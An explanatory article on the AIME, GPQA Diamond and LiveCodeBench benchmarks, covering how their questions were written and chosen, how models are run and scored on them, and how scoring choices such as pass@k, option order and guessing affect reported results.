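# What AIME, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench measure, and why language models are stress-tested on them

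## The three tests and why models write so much on them

Researchers and AI companies use three tests, AIME, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, to measure how well language models solve hard problems. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. AIME covers competition mathematics, GPQA Diamond covers graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench covers contest programming. The questions and final answers are short, and software can mark the answers. But many current models write pages of working before answering, so people also use the tests to check whether a model can keep a long piece of reasoning on track.

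AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a three-hour paper of 15 problems for high school students who have qualified through an earlier contest. There are two papers a year, so "AIME 2026" as a test for models means 30 problems. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, according to Inspect Evals' *AIME 2026* (2026), the notes to a public version of the test from the UK's AI Security Institute. Here is an invented example, easier than most real problems: for how many whole numbers n from 1 to 900 does 30 divide n² + n? The expression equals n(n + 1), which is always even, so it only needs to be divisible by 3 and 5. It is divisible by 3 for two in every three values of n, and by 5 for two in every five. Both are true for four in every fifteen, so the answer is 240. The marking software checks only this final answer, not the working.

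GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists in those fields. Here is an invented example. A spin-½ particle starts with its spin pointing up. One instrument measures the spin along an axis 60 degrees from the vertical, and a second then measures it along the vertical. What is the probability that the second reading is "down"? (A) 1/4, (B) 3/8, (C) 1/2, (D) 3/4. The tilted measurement gives "up" with probability 3/4 and "down" with probability 1/4, so someone who stops there would pick A. The second reading is "down" with probability 1/4 if the first was "up" and 3/4 if the first was "down", so the total is 3/4 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8, option B.

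LiveCodeBench is a growing collection of programming problems. They come from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. For example, a problem of this type might ask for a program that reads a target T and a shop's takings on N successive days, then prints the smallest number of consecutive days whose takings add up to at least T. For T = 9 and takings of 2, 4, 3, 5 and 1, the right output is 3. The model has to write the whole program, which the marking software runs on a set of test inputs. If N can be as large as 200,000, a program that tries every stretch of days has about twenty billion to check, so the model's method has to be efficient as well as correct. Because the collection keeps growing, a LiveCodeBench score means little without the dates of the problems used.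 DeepSeek used problems from August 2024 to January 2025, while *DoubtLess* (2026), a paper on reducing the computation used in reasoning, used 100 problems from January to April 2025.

### Where the long answers come from

Models read and write text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of longer ones. A thousand tokens of ordinary English is roughly 750 words. A model's chain of thought is the working it writes before its final answer, and a reasoning model is one that developers have trained to write a long chain of thought.

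DeepSeek's account of an early version of its model, R1-Zero, shows fairly clearly how the habit develops. The developers gave the model problems with known answers. They rewarded it for a correct final answer and for putting the working and the answer in the right places, but not for the quality of the working. As training went on, the answers grew steadily longer, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. The model went back over its steps and tried other routes, although this training included no worked examples of how to do so. The habit also drew on earlier training. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that the underlying model had already read a great deal of mathematics and code, including some text that OpenAI's models had written. Length and accuracy rose together, but only separate experiments can show whether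 the length caused the gain.

### One evaluation run, step by step

DeepSeek's procedure is a useful example because later papers copied much of it. A run starts with a prompt containing the question and instructions for formatting the answer. On GPQA Diamond, the model must end with a line containing the word "ANSWER" and a single letter. On mathematics problems, the usual instruction is to put the final answer in a box using a typesetting command. On LiveCodeBench, the model must write a Python program that reads its input and prints its output in a fixed way.

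At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. The temperature controls how random the draw is, and DeepSeek set it to 0.6. DeepSeek also used a setting called top-p to limit the draw to the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. A number called the seed fixes the random choices, so a new seed normally gives a different answer to the same question. DeepSeek tried removing the randomness by always taking the most likely token, but found that long answers then fell into repetition more often and that scores fluctuated between successive versions of the model.

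The token budget is the most tokens a model may write on one question before the software cuts it off. DeepSeek set it to 32,768. A model that reaches the limit while still working has usually given no final answer, so it gets no credit. The maintainers of Inspect Evals had to fix their handling of this case in May 2026, because their marking program crashed on an empty answer instead of marking it wrong. *DoubtLess* reports that, with a budget of 32,768, 13% of ordinary runs on AIME 2025 hit the limit, compared with 3% on AIME 2024 and 2% on LiveCodeBench. On GPQA Diamond the share was 0.3%, even with a smaller budget of 24,576. So a score on AIME 2025 depends on the budget more than a score on GPQA Diamond does, at least for that model.

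The software then extracts the final answer and marks it. For AIME it compares two integers, for GPQA Diamond it compares two letters, and for LiveCodeBench it runs the model's program. Extraction involves choices. *The Price of Thinking* (2026), a study of how models behave at different effort settings, counts only the last explicit answer, even if that answer is malformed and an earlier one looks fine.

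The last step is to repeat everything and average. DeepSeek collected 64 attempts at every AIME and GPQA question and 8 at every LiveCodeBench problem. For one question with k attempts, the formula is

pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k,

where each p is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. A model that gets a problem right in 48 of 64 attempts scores 0.75 on it, and the test score is the average over all the problems. Pass@1 is therefore the chance that a single attempt is correct. Some papers call this estimate avg@64, or avg@n for n attempts.

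The same 64 attempts can produce higher scores if they are counted differently. R1's pass@1 on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 was 79.8%. Scoring only the most common answer to each problem, a majority vote also written cons@64, gave 86.7%. Counting a problem as solved if any of the 64 attempts was right, which is pass@64, gave 90.0%. A comparison between models is therefore only fair if it uses the same measure for both.

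The number of attempts also differs from paper to paper. *QuestA* (2025), which trains models with partial solutions as hints, typically used 32. *PACE* (2026), on shortening chains of thought, used 16 on AIME and GPQA Diamond and 4 on LiveCodeBench. Inspect Evals' *GPQA* defaults to four passes through the questions. The obvious reason to make fewer attempts is to save compute. DeepSeek's setting requires 1,920 answers for AIME and 12,672 for GPQA Diamond, each possibly thousands of tokens long.

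### How long the answers are

*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) counts the tokens in five reasoning models' chains of thought on five tests. The table gives the averages for two of the models in their uncompressed form. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a small model with seven billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that DeepSeek trained on answers from R1. QwQ-32B is a larger model from Alibaba.

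| Test | Type of question | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 1,882 | 1,913 |
| MATH-500 | Competition-style mathematics | 3,937 | 4,494 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 9,911 | 10,071 |
| AIME, several years together | Competition mathematics | 12,733 | 15,345 |
| LiveCodeBench | Contest programming | 16,478 | 17,914 |

The smaller model writes close to 13,000 tokens for an average AIME problem, nearly seven times as many as for a GSM8K problem. The order of the five tests is the same for all five models. GPQA Diamond is perhaps the most striking row, because the models write about 10,000 tokens to choose one letter out of four.

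Researchers account for these differences when they set token limits. In its final evaluation, *Cliff Tokens* (2026), a study of where mathematical reasoning goes wrong, allowed 8,192 tokens per answer on GSM8K and 32,768 on AIME 2025.

The best comparable figures for a large model are those for R1 itself, which has 671 billion parameters and dates from January 2025. On 366 problems from mathematics contests held in 2024, it averaged 8,793 tokens of working and solved 61.8%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this kind of training, averaged 711 tokens on the same problems and solved 24.7%. R1 wrote more on harder problems, from under 100 tokens for a sum like 1 + 1 to more than 18,000 for the hardest contest problems. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the Nature version of the R1 paper, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) concede that the model still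 reasons too much on simple questions. Lotfi and colleagues found that making words like "wait" and "but" slightly less likely shortened the answers of uncompressed models by 6 to 10% on average, with no loss of average accuracy.

In preliminary runs for *The Price of Thinking*, Anthropic's Sonnet model, on its low effort setting, solved two AIME 2025 problems in about ten tokens each, too few for any hidden working. On the problems in the same positions in the 2026 exam, which came out after the model's stated training cutoff, it used 755 and 1,627 tokens. One explanation is contamination, meaning that test questions or close copies of them were in the training data, so the model could recall the answers. Two problems are at most a hint, and the paper treats them as one. Developers try to filter out test questions. DeepSeek removed any training text that shared ten consecutive words or symbols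 with a test question or its solution, about six million texts in mathematics alone, but it admits that a paraphrase would get through.

### How the three became a standard set

The move to these tests began because the older ones had become too easy. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which introduced the reasoning model o1 on 12 September 2024, explained that the best models did so well on GSM8K and MATH that those tests were no longer useful for telling them apart. OpenAI turned to AIME, which left more room for improvement. On the 2024 problems, GPT-4o had a pass@1 of 9.3% and o1 had 74.4%. OpenAI also used GPQA Diamond, on which GPT-4o scored 50.6% and o1 scored 77.3%. For programming, the post reported results from simulated Codeforces contests, not LiveCodeBench.

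LiveCodeBench joined the other two within weeks. In late November, Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview, an early version of the model in the table above. In *QwQ*, a blog post of 27 November, Willison (2024) described it as clearly inspired by o1. The comparison table in The Decoder's *Alibaba's QwQ model takes on OpenAI o1 with enhanced reasoning capabilities* covers GPQA, AIME, MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench. So the combination is older than R1, which is sometimes credited with introducing it.

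In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download, along with six smaller models and a detailed description of the test procedure. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, 71.5% on GPQA Diamond and 65.9% on LiveCodeBench. People who modified one of these models could compare their results with the published scores, which is probably a large part of why the three tests continued to be used together. *QuestA* explicitly follows DeepSeek's evaluation method and uses the same limit of 32,768 tokens. *PACE* and *DoubtLess*, both from 2026, still use all three tests.

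A test's popularity is separate from its validity, the degree to which a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. For example, OpenAI reported in its post that o1 did better on GPQA Diamond than the experts with PhDs the company had recruited to answer the questions. OpenAI added that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects", only better at some problems that a PhD should be able to solve. The score supports this narrower claim much better than the broader one.

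### Two meanings of "stress test"

People who call these benchmarks stress tests can mean two things. One is that the problems push a model to the limit of its ability. *SPOT* (2026), a paper on compressing chains of thought, uses the word this way when it says that AIME problems "further stress long-horizon reasoning". A test can only do this while models still fail a fair share of its problems. The strongest models now score near the top of all three, so these benchmarks mostly no longer push them to their limit.

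The other meaning of stress-testing is checking whether a model still performs well over a long answer after someone has changed it, usually to make it cheaper to run. A common change is quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits. When Lotfi and colleagues used a method called GPTQ to cut the weights of the 7B model in the table from 16 bits to 3, its accuracy fell from 91.1% to 90.1% on GSM8K, but from 45.6% to 30.0% on AIME. Anyone who had checked only GSM8K would have thought the compressed model was nearly as good as the original.

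Compression could do more damage in longer answers, because every token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Suppose that compression adds one fatal error per 20,000 tokens on average, and that these errors are independent. An answer of 1,882 tokens then has about a 91% chance of avoiding one, and an answer of 12,733 tokens only about 53%. Real models are less fragile than this, since they can notice an error and go back.

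But AIME problems are also harder than GSM8K problems, and a model that can barely solve a problem is more likely to fail it after the model is degraded. The other results for the same compressed model suggest that answer length doesn't fully explain the losses. LiveCodeBench has the longest answers of the five tests, but the model lost 10.5 points there, compared with 15.6 on AIME.

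## How the questions were written, chosen and tried on people

A problem's difficulty depends on who is trying to solve it, and these three tests were designed with different solvers in mind. The AIME's organisers write for talented teenagers. The GPQA team wanted questions that clever people outside the field could not answer even with internet access. The LiveCodeBench team took problems meant for human programmers and kept the ones they thought the models of 2024 had some chance of solving. These choices affect what a score means, especially when someone reports that a model has beaten people.

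### AIME: the second round of a student competition

The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) uses the AIME as one step in choosing the US team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Students first take a multiple-choice contest, the AMC 10 or the AMC 12. The MAA invites at least the top 2.5% of scorers on the AMC 10 and the top 5% on the AMC 12 to take the AIME. An older MAA page describes the AIME's purpose as "further challenge and recognition" for students with exceptional mathematical ability. The best of them go on to one of two national olympiads, the USAMO or the USAJMO, where they have nine hours over two days to write proofs for six problems.

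The AIME therefore has to separate very good students from one another, so it must be too hard for most of them to finish. It also counted heavily in the MAA's 2026 rankings, which used an index equal to a student's AMC score, out of 150, plus 20 times their AIME score. A student with 120 on the AMC 12 and 9 on the AIME had an index of 120 + 20 × 9 = 300, and one more correct AIME answer would have raised it to 320.

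The MAA sets two papers each year, AIME I and AIME II, because some students can't make the first date, and it disqualifies anyone who takes both. The maintainers of Inspect Evals and similar collections join the papers into one test of 30 problems. No student has sat that combined test, so there are no student scores out of 30 to compare with a model's. In August 2026 the MAA announced that the 2027 AIME would take place within a single two-day window, with no AIME II. If that means only one set of questions, "AIME 2027" will give model testers 15 problems instead of 30.

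Each paper gets harder as it goes on. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the questions on a common scale with olympiad problems. It combined ratings from Art of Problem Solving, a company that trains students for contests, with a finer scale by Evan Chen, a coach of the US olympiad team. Problems from the USAMO and the International Mathematical Olympiad take up levels 7 to 9. The AIME runs from 2 to 6:

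| Difficulty rating | Questions on each AIME paper | Number in a 30-problem test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1–3 | 6 |
| 3 | 4–6 | 6 |
| 4 | 7–10 | 8 |
| 5 | 11–13 | 6 |
| 6 | 14–15 | 4 |

The ratings are rough. AoPS Wiki's *Competition ratings*, the community page behind much of the scale, rates question 10 at level 5 and question 13 at level 6, both one level higher than Epoch AI does. Another list on the same page puts the first five questions at 3 to 3.5. Still, the ratings all follow the same order of difficulty. Epoch AI found that several models were already scoring above 95% at every level up to 5 on the 2025 papers, so these models can differ noticeably only on the last two questions of each paper. That leaves four questions, each worth 3.3 percentage points.

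Question 7 on the 2017 AIME II, a problem from the middle of the paper that the AoPS Wiki rates at 3.75, illustrates the level. It asks how many integers k from −500 to 500 give the equation log(kx) = 2 log(x + 2) exactly one real solution. Removing the logarithms leaves kx = (x + 2)², or x² + (4 − k)x + 4 = 0, with the condition that kx and x + 2 are both positive. The two roots multiply to 4. If k is negative, the roots are different and both negative, so one lies between −2 and 0 and the other below −2. Only the first makes x + 2 positive, so each of the 500 negative values of k gives one solution. For k = 0 the logarithm is undefined, and for k from 1 to 7 there are no real roots. At k = 8 the roots coincide at x = 2, which adds one more value, and above 8 there are two valid solutions, so the answer is 501.

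The problem requires only school algebra, but a student who forgets the conditions and just looks for a repeated root finds k = 0 and k = 8, and wrongly answers 2.

### How students do on it

Most students who qualify for the AIME solve fewer than half of the problems. MAA's *2010 Composite AIME / AMC Matrix for All Participants*, the organiser's most detailed published breakdown, is old but covers 6,528 students. Their average score was 4.92 out of 15, or 33%. About 10% solved ten or more problems, 394 students solved none, and five solved all 15. The table also shows how different the AIME is from the AMC, the round before it. The nine students with perfect AMC scores scored between 2 and 13 on the AIME.

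Average scores have been higher recently, at 6.26 on the 2026 AIME I and 6.55 on the AIME II, compared with 4.28 and 4.40 on the two 2023 papers. Easier questions, better-prepared students and cheating could all raise an average, and the averages alone don't show the cause. (The MAA gave the integrity of the competition as its reason for the 2027 changes.) So a given percentage probably doesn't mean quite the same on the 2023 papers as on the 2026 papers, for a student or for a model. Even within a year, the MAA may set different qualifying scores for different versions of its exams if the results differ a lot.

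In 2026, the MAA invited roughly the top 11% of participants to the olympiads, according to its *2026 USAMO and USAJMO Invitations Determined*. Before the event, it had estimated that about 600 students would be invited.

People who compare models with students usually choose a much higher bar. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), a project that runs models on new mathematics contests soon after they take place, gives 84.4% as the performance of the top 1% of AIME participants. This figure must combine several scores, because a single student can score 80% (12 out of 15) or 86.7% (13 out of 15) but nothing in between. It is in line with data from 2010, when a student needed 13 out of 15 to be in the top 1%.

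In MathArena's tests on the 2025 AIME, ten of the twelve models in the main results table beat this figure, with GPT-5 highest at 95.0%. A year earlier, OpenAI made a similar comparison, placing o1 among the top 500 students in the country.

These comparisons are fair but limited. They set models against a very select group, since everyone who takes the AIME has already done well in an earlier round, but the conditions differ. Students work alone for three hours without a calculator, and each has one attempt. Balunovic and colleagues gave each model four attempts at every problem and averaged the results, which doesn't favour the model but does reduce the effect of chance on its score. Models also have a token budget instead of a three-hour limit.

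The AIME helps pick an olympiad team, but it attracted model testers for largely different reasons. Contest organisers check that their problems are original, so the testers don't have to, and whole-number answers are easy to mark. The problems also need to be hard enough for the models. Balunovic and colleagues also tried Kangaroo, a well-known contest for a broader range of pupils, but dropped it because models could already solve it.

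### GPQA: questions that outsiders cannot look up

Researchers created GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) to support research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising an AI system that knows more than its supervisors. Experiments on this problem need questions that specialists can answer but intelligent people from outside the field can't, even with an online search. The outsiders can then act as the supervisors. If they reach the right answers with the help of an AI system, as checked against the specialists' answers, the method of supervision works.

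This explains why the team spent so much on people it expected to fail. David Rein, the lead author, described the process in a post on the NYU website. A specialist wrote a question, and a second specialist in the same field tried to answer it and commented on it. The writer could then revise the question once. Then another specialist and three non-experts tried to answer it.

Rein gives a simplified budget of two hours per question, with 30 minutes for writing it, 15 minutes for each of the two expert checks and 20 minutes for each of the three non-expert attempts. At nearly $100 an hour, a question cost about $200, and the whole dataset cost about $120,000, excluding Rein's salary. The non-experts actually spent more than 35 minutes on each question on average, which Rein attributes to their own interest and to large bonuses for correct answers.

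The bonuses matter because a low score wouldn't show that the questions were hard if the non-experts weren't trying. The leaderboard site Steel.dev reports that non-experts with free use of the web scored 34%, compared with 25% for random guessing. If they either found the answer or guessed blindly among the four options, they found it for only 12% of questions, since 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.25 = 0.34. People can often rule out an option or two, so the true share may be lower. By this measure the questions were hard for non-experts to answer by searching the web, as intended, at least with the search tools of 2023.

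Across the full collection, expert validators chose the writer's answer 65% of the time. A disagreement could mean that the question was faulty or that the validator had made a mistake on a difficult question, so Rein's team read all of the validators' responses. In a quarter of the disagreements, the validator had admitted a mistake or described one afterwards. Counting these cases as agreements adds nearly 9 percentage points (a quarter of 35%) and gives the other figure that people often quote, 74%. This figure estimates how often experts agree that the answer is right, and is not a score that anyone achieved.

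Questions went through only one round of revision, so some known problems remained. In one physics question, the second expert spotted a misuse of terminology after that round, too late to correct it. Rein thinks more time per question would help, but notes that costs could easily reach the high six figures or more. Recruiting is also difficult, because the people with the deepest knowledge mostly have good jobs and don't need the extra income. He argues that cheaper methods, such as collecting questions from the internet or having models write them, often produce better agreement but worse validity, and he considers validity more important.

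### The Diamond subset and the trouble with its expert score

GPQA Diamond is the part of GPQA that nearly everyone now uses. It has 198 of the main set's 448 questions, by Steel.dev's count. According to Rein, a question qualified if both expert validators answered it correctly, or if one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake.

This is a sensible way to remove faulty questions, but it probably also removes some good ones. Rein points out in the NYU post that even experts in the same narrow field can know different things, and a sound question that only its writer could answer would be left out. Because the rule in Rein's post keeps the questions that experts got right, it favors questions that are easier for experts, though they are certainly hard for outsiders. Journalists and leaderboards still often call Diamond the hardest part of GPQA, and Steel.dev describes the selection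 as one for difficulty as well as quality.

The validators' accuracy on Diamond is a poor measure of human ability because the team selected the questions partly by whether the validators answered them correctly. For every question in the subset, either one or both of its two expert validators were right. If both had been right on all 198, the validators would have scored 100%, however often they were wrong on the questions the team left out.

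Suppose, for example, that experts have an 80% chance of answering each question correctly in half of a collection and a 50% chance in the other half, for an average of 65%. The team keeps a question only if two experts both get it right. This keeps 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the easier half and 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the harder half, or about 45% of the collection, and 72% of the surviving questions are from the easier half. The two original experts scored 100% on these questions, but a new expert would average 0.72 × 80% + 0.28 × 50%, or about 72%. Of the 35-point rise from 65% to 100%, about 7 points come from keeping easier questions and about 28 come from luck that a new expert would not share.

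A useful human score has to come from people who played no part in selecting the questions. OpenAI recruited such a group, experts with PhDs, for its tests of o1. They scored just under 70% on Diamond, according to a news report that Human Progress quotes. This is the best human figure to compare with a model's score on Diamond, and it is well below what the validators' record would suggest. Even so, o1's lead over the experts in 2024 looks modest, at about 15 questions out of 198.

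OpenAI's experts missed about 30% of questions whose answers at least one other specialist had independently reached. Most of those questions are presumably sound, so many of the misses must have been the experts' own mistakes. Validators' mistakes therefore probably account for more of the 35% disagreement in the full collection than the quarter that they admitted to.

"Expert" is a loose term here. Someone with a PhD in organic chemistry may be unable to answer a question about quantum computing, or even one about a different branch of chemistry. A group's score depends on how closely its members' specialities match the questions, how long they work and how much they care about the result. One group scored just under 70%. A model that scores 90% has beaten that group, but not necessarily the best specialist on each question, including the person who wrote it.

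### LiveCodeBench: contest problems chosen for the models of 2024

Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) introduced the third test in *LiveCodeBench*, when the usual programming test was HumanEval, a set of small, isolated exercises. They suspected that developers had tuned some models to HumanEval. One small DeepSeek model solved 59.8% of the problems in an improved version of HumanEval, but only 26.3% of the easy problems in LiveCodeBench. They also worried about contamination, so they recorded the contest date of every problem, which lets testers choose problems newer than a given model.

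Rather than write questions, the team relied on contests that thousands of people enter, where unclear or faulty problems tend to come to light quickly. The version in the paper has 511 problems from May 2023 to May 2024:

| Source | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder | 99 | 91 | 77 | 267 |
| LeetCode | 79 | 113 | 43 | 235 |
| Codeforces | 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| All | 182 | 206 | 123 | 511 |

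Codeforces supplied less than 2% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, which people often describe as a collection from three sites. The team found Codeforces problems considerably harder than those from the other two sites, and Codeforces does not publish its longer test cases in full.

The difficulty levels are defined differently for each site. Jain and colleagues kept LeetCode's own labels. For AtCoder they used the site's numerical ratings, counting problems below 200 as easy, those from 200 up to 400 as medium, and those from 400 to 500 as hard. On Codeforces, easy problems are rated 800, medium ones above 800 and up to 1,000, and hard ones above 1,000 and up to 1,300. The two numerical scales are unrelated, so an AtCoder rating can't be compared with a Codeforces rating.

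The LiveCodeBench team took AtCoder problems only from the beginner contests and deliberately avoided the two series for advanced competitors. It took Codeforces problems only from Divisions 3 and 4, the contests for less experienced participants. A "hard" problem in LiveCodeBench is therefore hard for someone in the early or middle stages of competitive programming, but not by olympiad standards.

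There was a good reason for this in 2024. A problem that no model can solve doesn't help to compare models, and Jain and colleagues note that GPT-4 had a Codeforces rating of only 392, in the bottom 5% of participants. On Codeforces, a problem's rating is roughly the rating of a contestant who has an even chance of solving it. By the usual formula for ratings of this kind, a contestant rated r solves a problem rated d with probability

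1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400)).

For GPT-4, this gives about a 9% chance of solving the easiest problems, rated 800, and about 0.5% for a problem rated 1,300. Models would have failed almost all problems rated 2,000 or 3,000. The strongest models then available still struggled with the problems that were kept. GPT-4-Turbo, one of the two best performers in the paper, solved 24.5% of the medium problems.

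By the same formula, a contestant rated 1,900, where Codeforces starts to award the title of candidate master, would solve a problem rated 1,300 about 97% of the time. Thousands of people are better than this contestant. The upper limit on difficulty made LiveCodeBench informative in 2024, but it prevents the benchmark from measuring further progress once a model reaches this level. Later additions to the collection may have a different mix of difficulties.

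LiveCodeBench Pro is a separate benchmark that a different group of researchers introduced in 2025. Its problems come from Codeforces, the International Collegiate Programming Contest and the International Olympiad in Informatics, and include the very difficult ones that were left out of LiveCodeBench. Olympiad medallists helped classify the problems and analyse the models' failures. A model that solves nearly all of LiveCodeBench can still fail many problems in LiveCodeBench Pro.

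For practical reasons, Jain and colleagues also left out problems that included images and problems that accepted several correct answers, the latter because the marking software compares a program's output with a fixed one. Excluding the second kind changes the test slightly, since contests often ask for any arrangement that satisfies a list of conditions, and finding one is a separate skill. LiveCodeBench mostly uses problems with one right output for every input.

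Human results for LiveCodeBench are harder to use than those for the other two tests. Contestants have attempted all of the problems, often in large numbers, and the ratings reflect their results. But they chose which contests to enter and which problems to spend time on, and on many sites they could submit again after a failure, so the share of contestants who solved a problem is not the human equivalent of pass@1. A rating such as 1,300 is a more meaningful comparison, but only nine of the 511 problems have one in that form.

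### The three tasks that most people leave out

A reported LiveCodeBench score almost always measures how well a model writes programs from problem descriptions. Jain and colleagues included three other tasks in the suite because programmers do more than write new code.

In self-repair, the model receives its own failed program with the error message or the test it failed, and gets a chance to fix it. In code execution, the model receives a short program and an input, and must work out the output without running the program. The team drew the 479 examples for this task from about 2,000 correct solutions that people had submitted to LeetCode. In test output prediction, the model receives only the problem description and an input, and must give the correct output. For the invented problem about shop takings in the previous section, the model would receive the target of 9 and the five daily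 figures, and have to answer 3.

Leaving these tasks out usually makes little difference to the ranking of models. Across the models in the paper, scores for writing programs had a correlation of 0.98 with scores for repairing them and 0.89 with scores for predicting what they do, where 1 is a perfect correlation. But the models varied widely in ability, and it is easy to rank a weak model below a strong one on any task. The order did change among the leading models. Claude 3 Opus did better than GPT-4-Turbo at predicting test outputs, but not at writing programs. Self-repair also helped some models far more than others, raising GPT-4-Turbo's score on medium problems from 24.5% to 36.9% but Gemini Pro's only from 8.5% to 9.4%. That difference is useful to someone choosing a model to debug code, and the standard score doesn't show it.

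### Intended solutions and actual ones

In the GPQA records, an expert called the physics question with the misused term a tricky one from a graduate course in quantum computing. The expert noted that a solver's first impulse would be to start calculating, but that it was quicker to rule out the wrong options using two general conditions, so the solver "could have found the right answer by elimination". The expert liked the question despite having made a careless mistake on it.

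Comments like this are good evidence of what a question was meant to require and how carefully people checked it, but they can't show how a model reaches its answer. A model might do the calculation, eliminate options as the expert suggested, or recognise a similar problem from its training. The AIME has the same difficulty. Balunovic and colleagues warn that a model can reach a correct final answer by recognising a pattern or by trying every case. The MAA presumably wanted students to solve the logarithm problem by reasoning about the roots, but someone could get the same mark by testing enough values of k to see where the number of solutions changes and arriving at 501.

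## How answers are marked and what each format lets through

Software can mark an answer to any of the three tests in seconds, without anyone reading the working. Marking proofs takes far more effort. For the olympiad problems in MathArena, Balunovic and colleagues had experts write a marking scheme and two judges grade every solution independently. That is feasible for six problems, but not for the 12,672 answers DeepSeek collected on GPQA Diamond for a single model.

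Free-text answers are also hard for software to mark because many wordings can be correct. Multiple choice avoids this by accepting only one letter. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) traces the format to Frederick J. Kelly, who introduced it in 1916 as a quick and objective alternative to marking essays. Kelly later warned that such tests encouraged people to look for shortcuts. Whole-number answers and program tests also save time, but each format gives undeserved credit in its own way.

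### Guessing a number and guessing a letter

An AIME answer has 1,000 possible values, so a blind guess is right 0.1% of the time. Guessing on all 30 problems would yield 0.03 correct answers on average, so guessing adds almost nothing to pass@1.

Informed guesses are a bigger problem. A solver can test values until a pattern appears, as with the logarithm problem above, and a partial solution can reduce the number of possible answers. If a solver works out that the answer is a positive multiple of 60, only 16 values are left, and a guess has about a 6% chance of being right.

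On GPQA Diamond, blind guessing scores 25%. The calculation for GPQA's non-experts also works for models. If a model truly solves a share s of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest, then

score = s + (1 − s)/4, which gives s = (4 × score − 1)/3.

If a model guesses at random among the four options whenever it can't solve a GPQA Diamond question, a score of 40% means that it solved only 20% of the questions, and a score of 96% means that it solved about 94.7%. Correcting for guessing therefore lowers weak models' scores more than strong ones' and widens the gap between any two models by a third. OpenAI's figures of 50.6% for GPT-4o and 77.3% for o1 become about 34% and 70%.

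The formula assumes that a model either solves a question or guesses at random among all four options, which is rarely true. A model that could always rule out two wrong options but had to guess between the other two would score 50%, and the formula would credit it with solving a third of the questions when it had solved none. The formula can also underestimate a model, because question writers include tempting wrong answers. In the invented question about the spinning particle, someone who forgets the second measurement confidently picks A. A model that often makes mistakes like this gets fewer than a quarter of its unsolved questions right, so the correction subtracts too much from its score.

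### What the four options give away

Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model to pick the right answer from the options alone, without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, where guessing gives 25%. It scored 34% on SuperGPQA, an expanded version of GPQA that other researchers built with the help of language models, where guessing among ten options gives 10%. The right options in these tests must therefore differ from the wrong ones in ways a model can detect. GPQA's creators took steps to prevent this, so the results don't show that GPQA Diamond has the same weakness.

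Removing the options tests more directly what they contribute. Many GPQA questions are too vague without them, but human annotators agreed that 126 of the 198 in Diamond still had one clear answer. The models wrote their own answers to these, and another model checked whether each one matched the reference answer. Scores fell by more than 20%, and the best model got 60%. Blind guessing can't explain the whole fall. A model that solved 60% without options and guessed at the rest would score 70% with them, but the best model must have scored above 75% with options if its score fell by more than 20% to reach 60%.

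The length of the answers suggests another reason. Models wrote more when they were given answer options, because they usually worked out an answer first and tried again if it wasn't on the list. A model can therefore catch some of its mistakes by checking the list, which it couldn't do with a real scientific problem. The list probably also accounts for some of the roughly 10,000 tokens that models write to choose one letter.

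The order of the options can affect the score. In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 20 open models of up to 32 billion parameters on GPQA Diamond. In the baseline runs, the options were lettered A to D in order and the right answer was always A. Moving the right answer to another position changed scores by 1.1 to 12.4 points, depending on the model. Keeping the right answer first but reordering the letters changed scores by 5.0 to 16.0 points. Repeating the baseline runs changed scores by at most 0.7 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

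Scores were generally highest when the right answer was always A, and some evaluation programs use that arrangement by default. Suppose a model solves half of the questions and guesses A on 40% of the rest. It scores 70% if A is always right, but 62.5% if the software shuffles the options. Zhu and colleagues also ran four of the small models that DeepSeek released with R1. With the right answer always at A, these scored 2.2 to 6.5 points higher on GPQA Diamond than DeepSeek reported. On AIME 2024, which has no options, three of the four scored slightly lower than DeepSeek's figures. Other settings may have differed too, but the pattern fits an advantage from the fixed position.

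Shuffling the options removes this advantage. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) proposes the stricter method of altering the options several times and giving credit only for consistently correct answers. A model guessing at random would get all four of four versions of a four-option question right only once in 256 tries, on average.

### Why pass@k rewards guessing

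The chance of a lucky guess grows with every extra attempt. If each attempt is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The table compares blind guessing with results from *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) for a mathematics model with seven billion parameters on the 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024.

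| Attempts (k) | Blind guessing, AIME | 7B model, AIME | Blind guessing, GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 8.4% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 18.3% | 68.4% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 28.3% | 99.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 36.3% | over 99.9% |
| 256 | 22.6% | 44.4% | over 99.9% |
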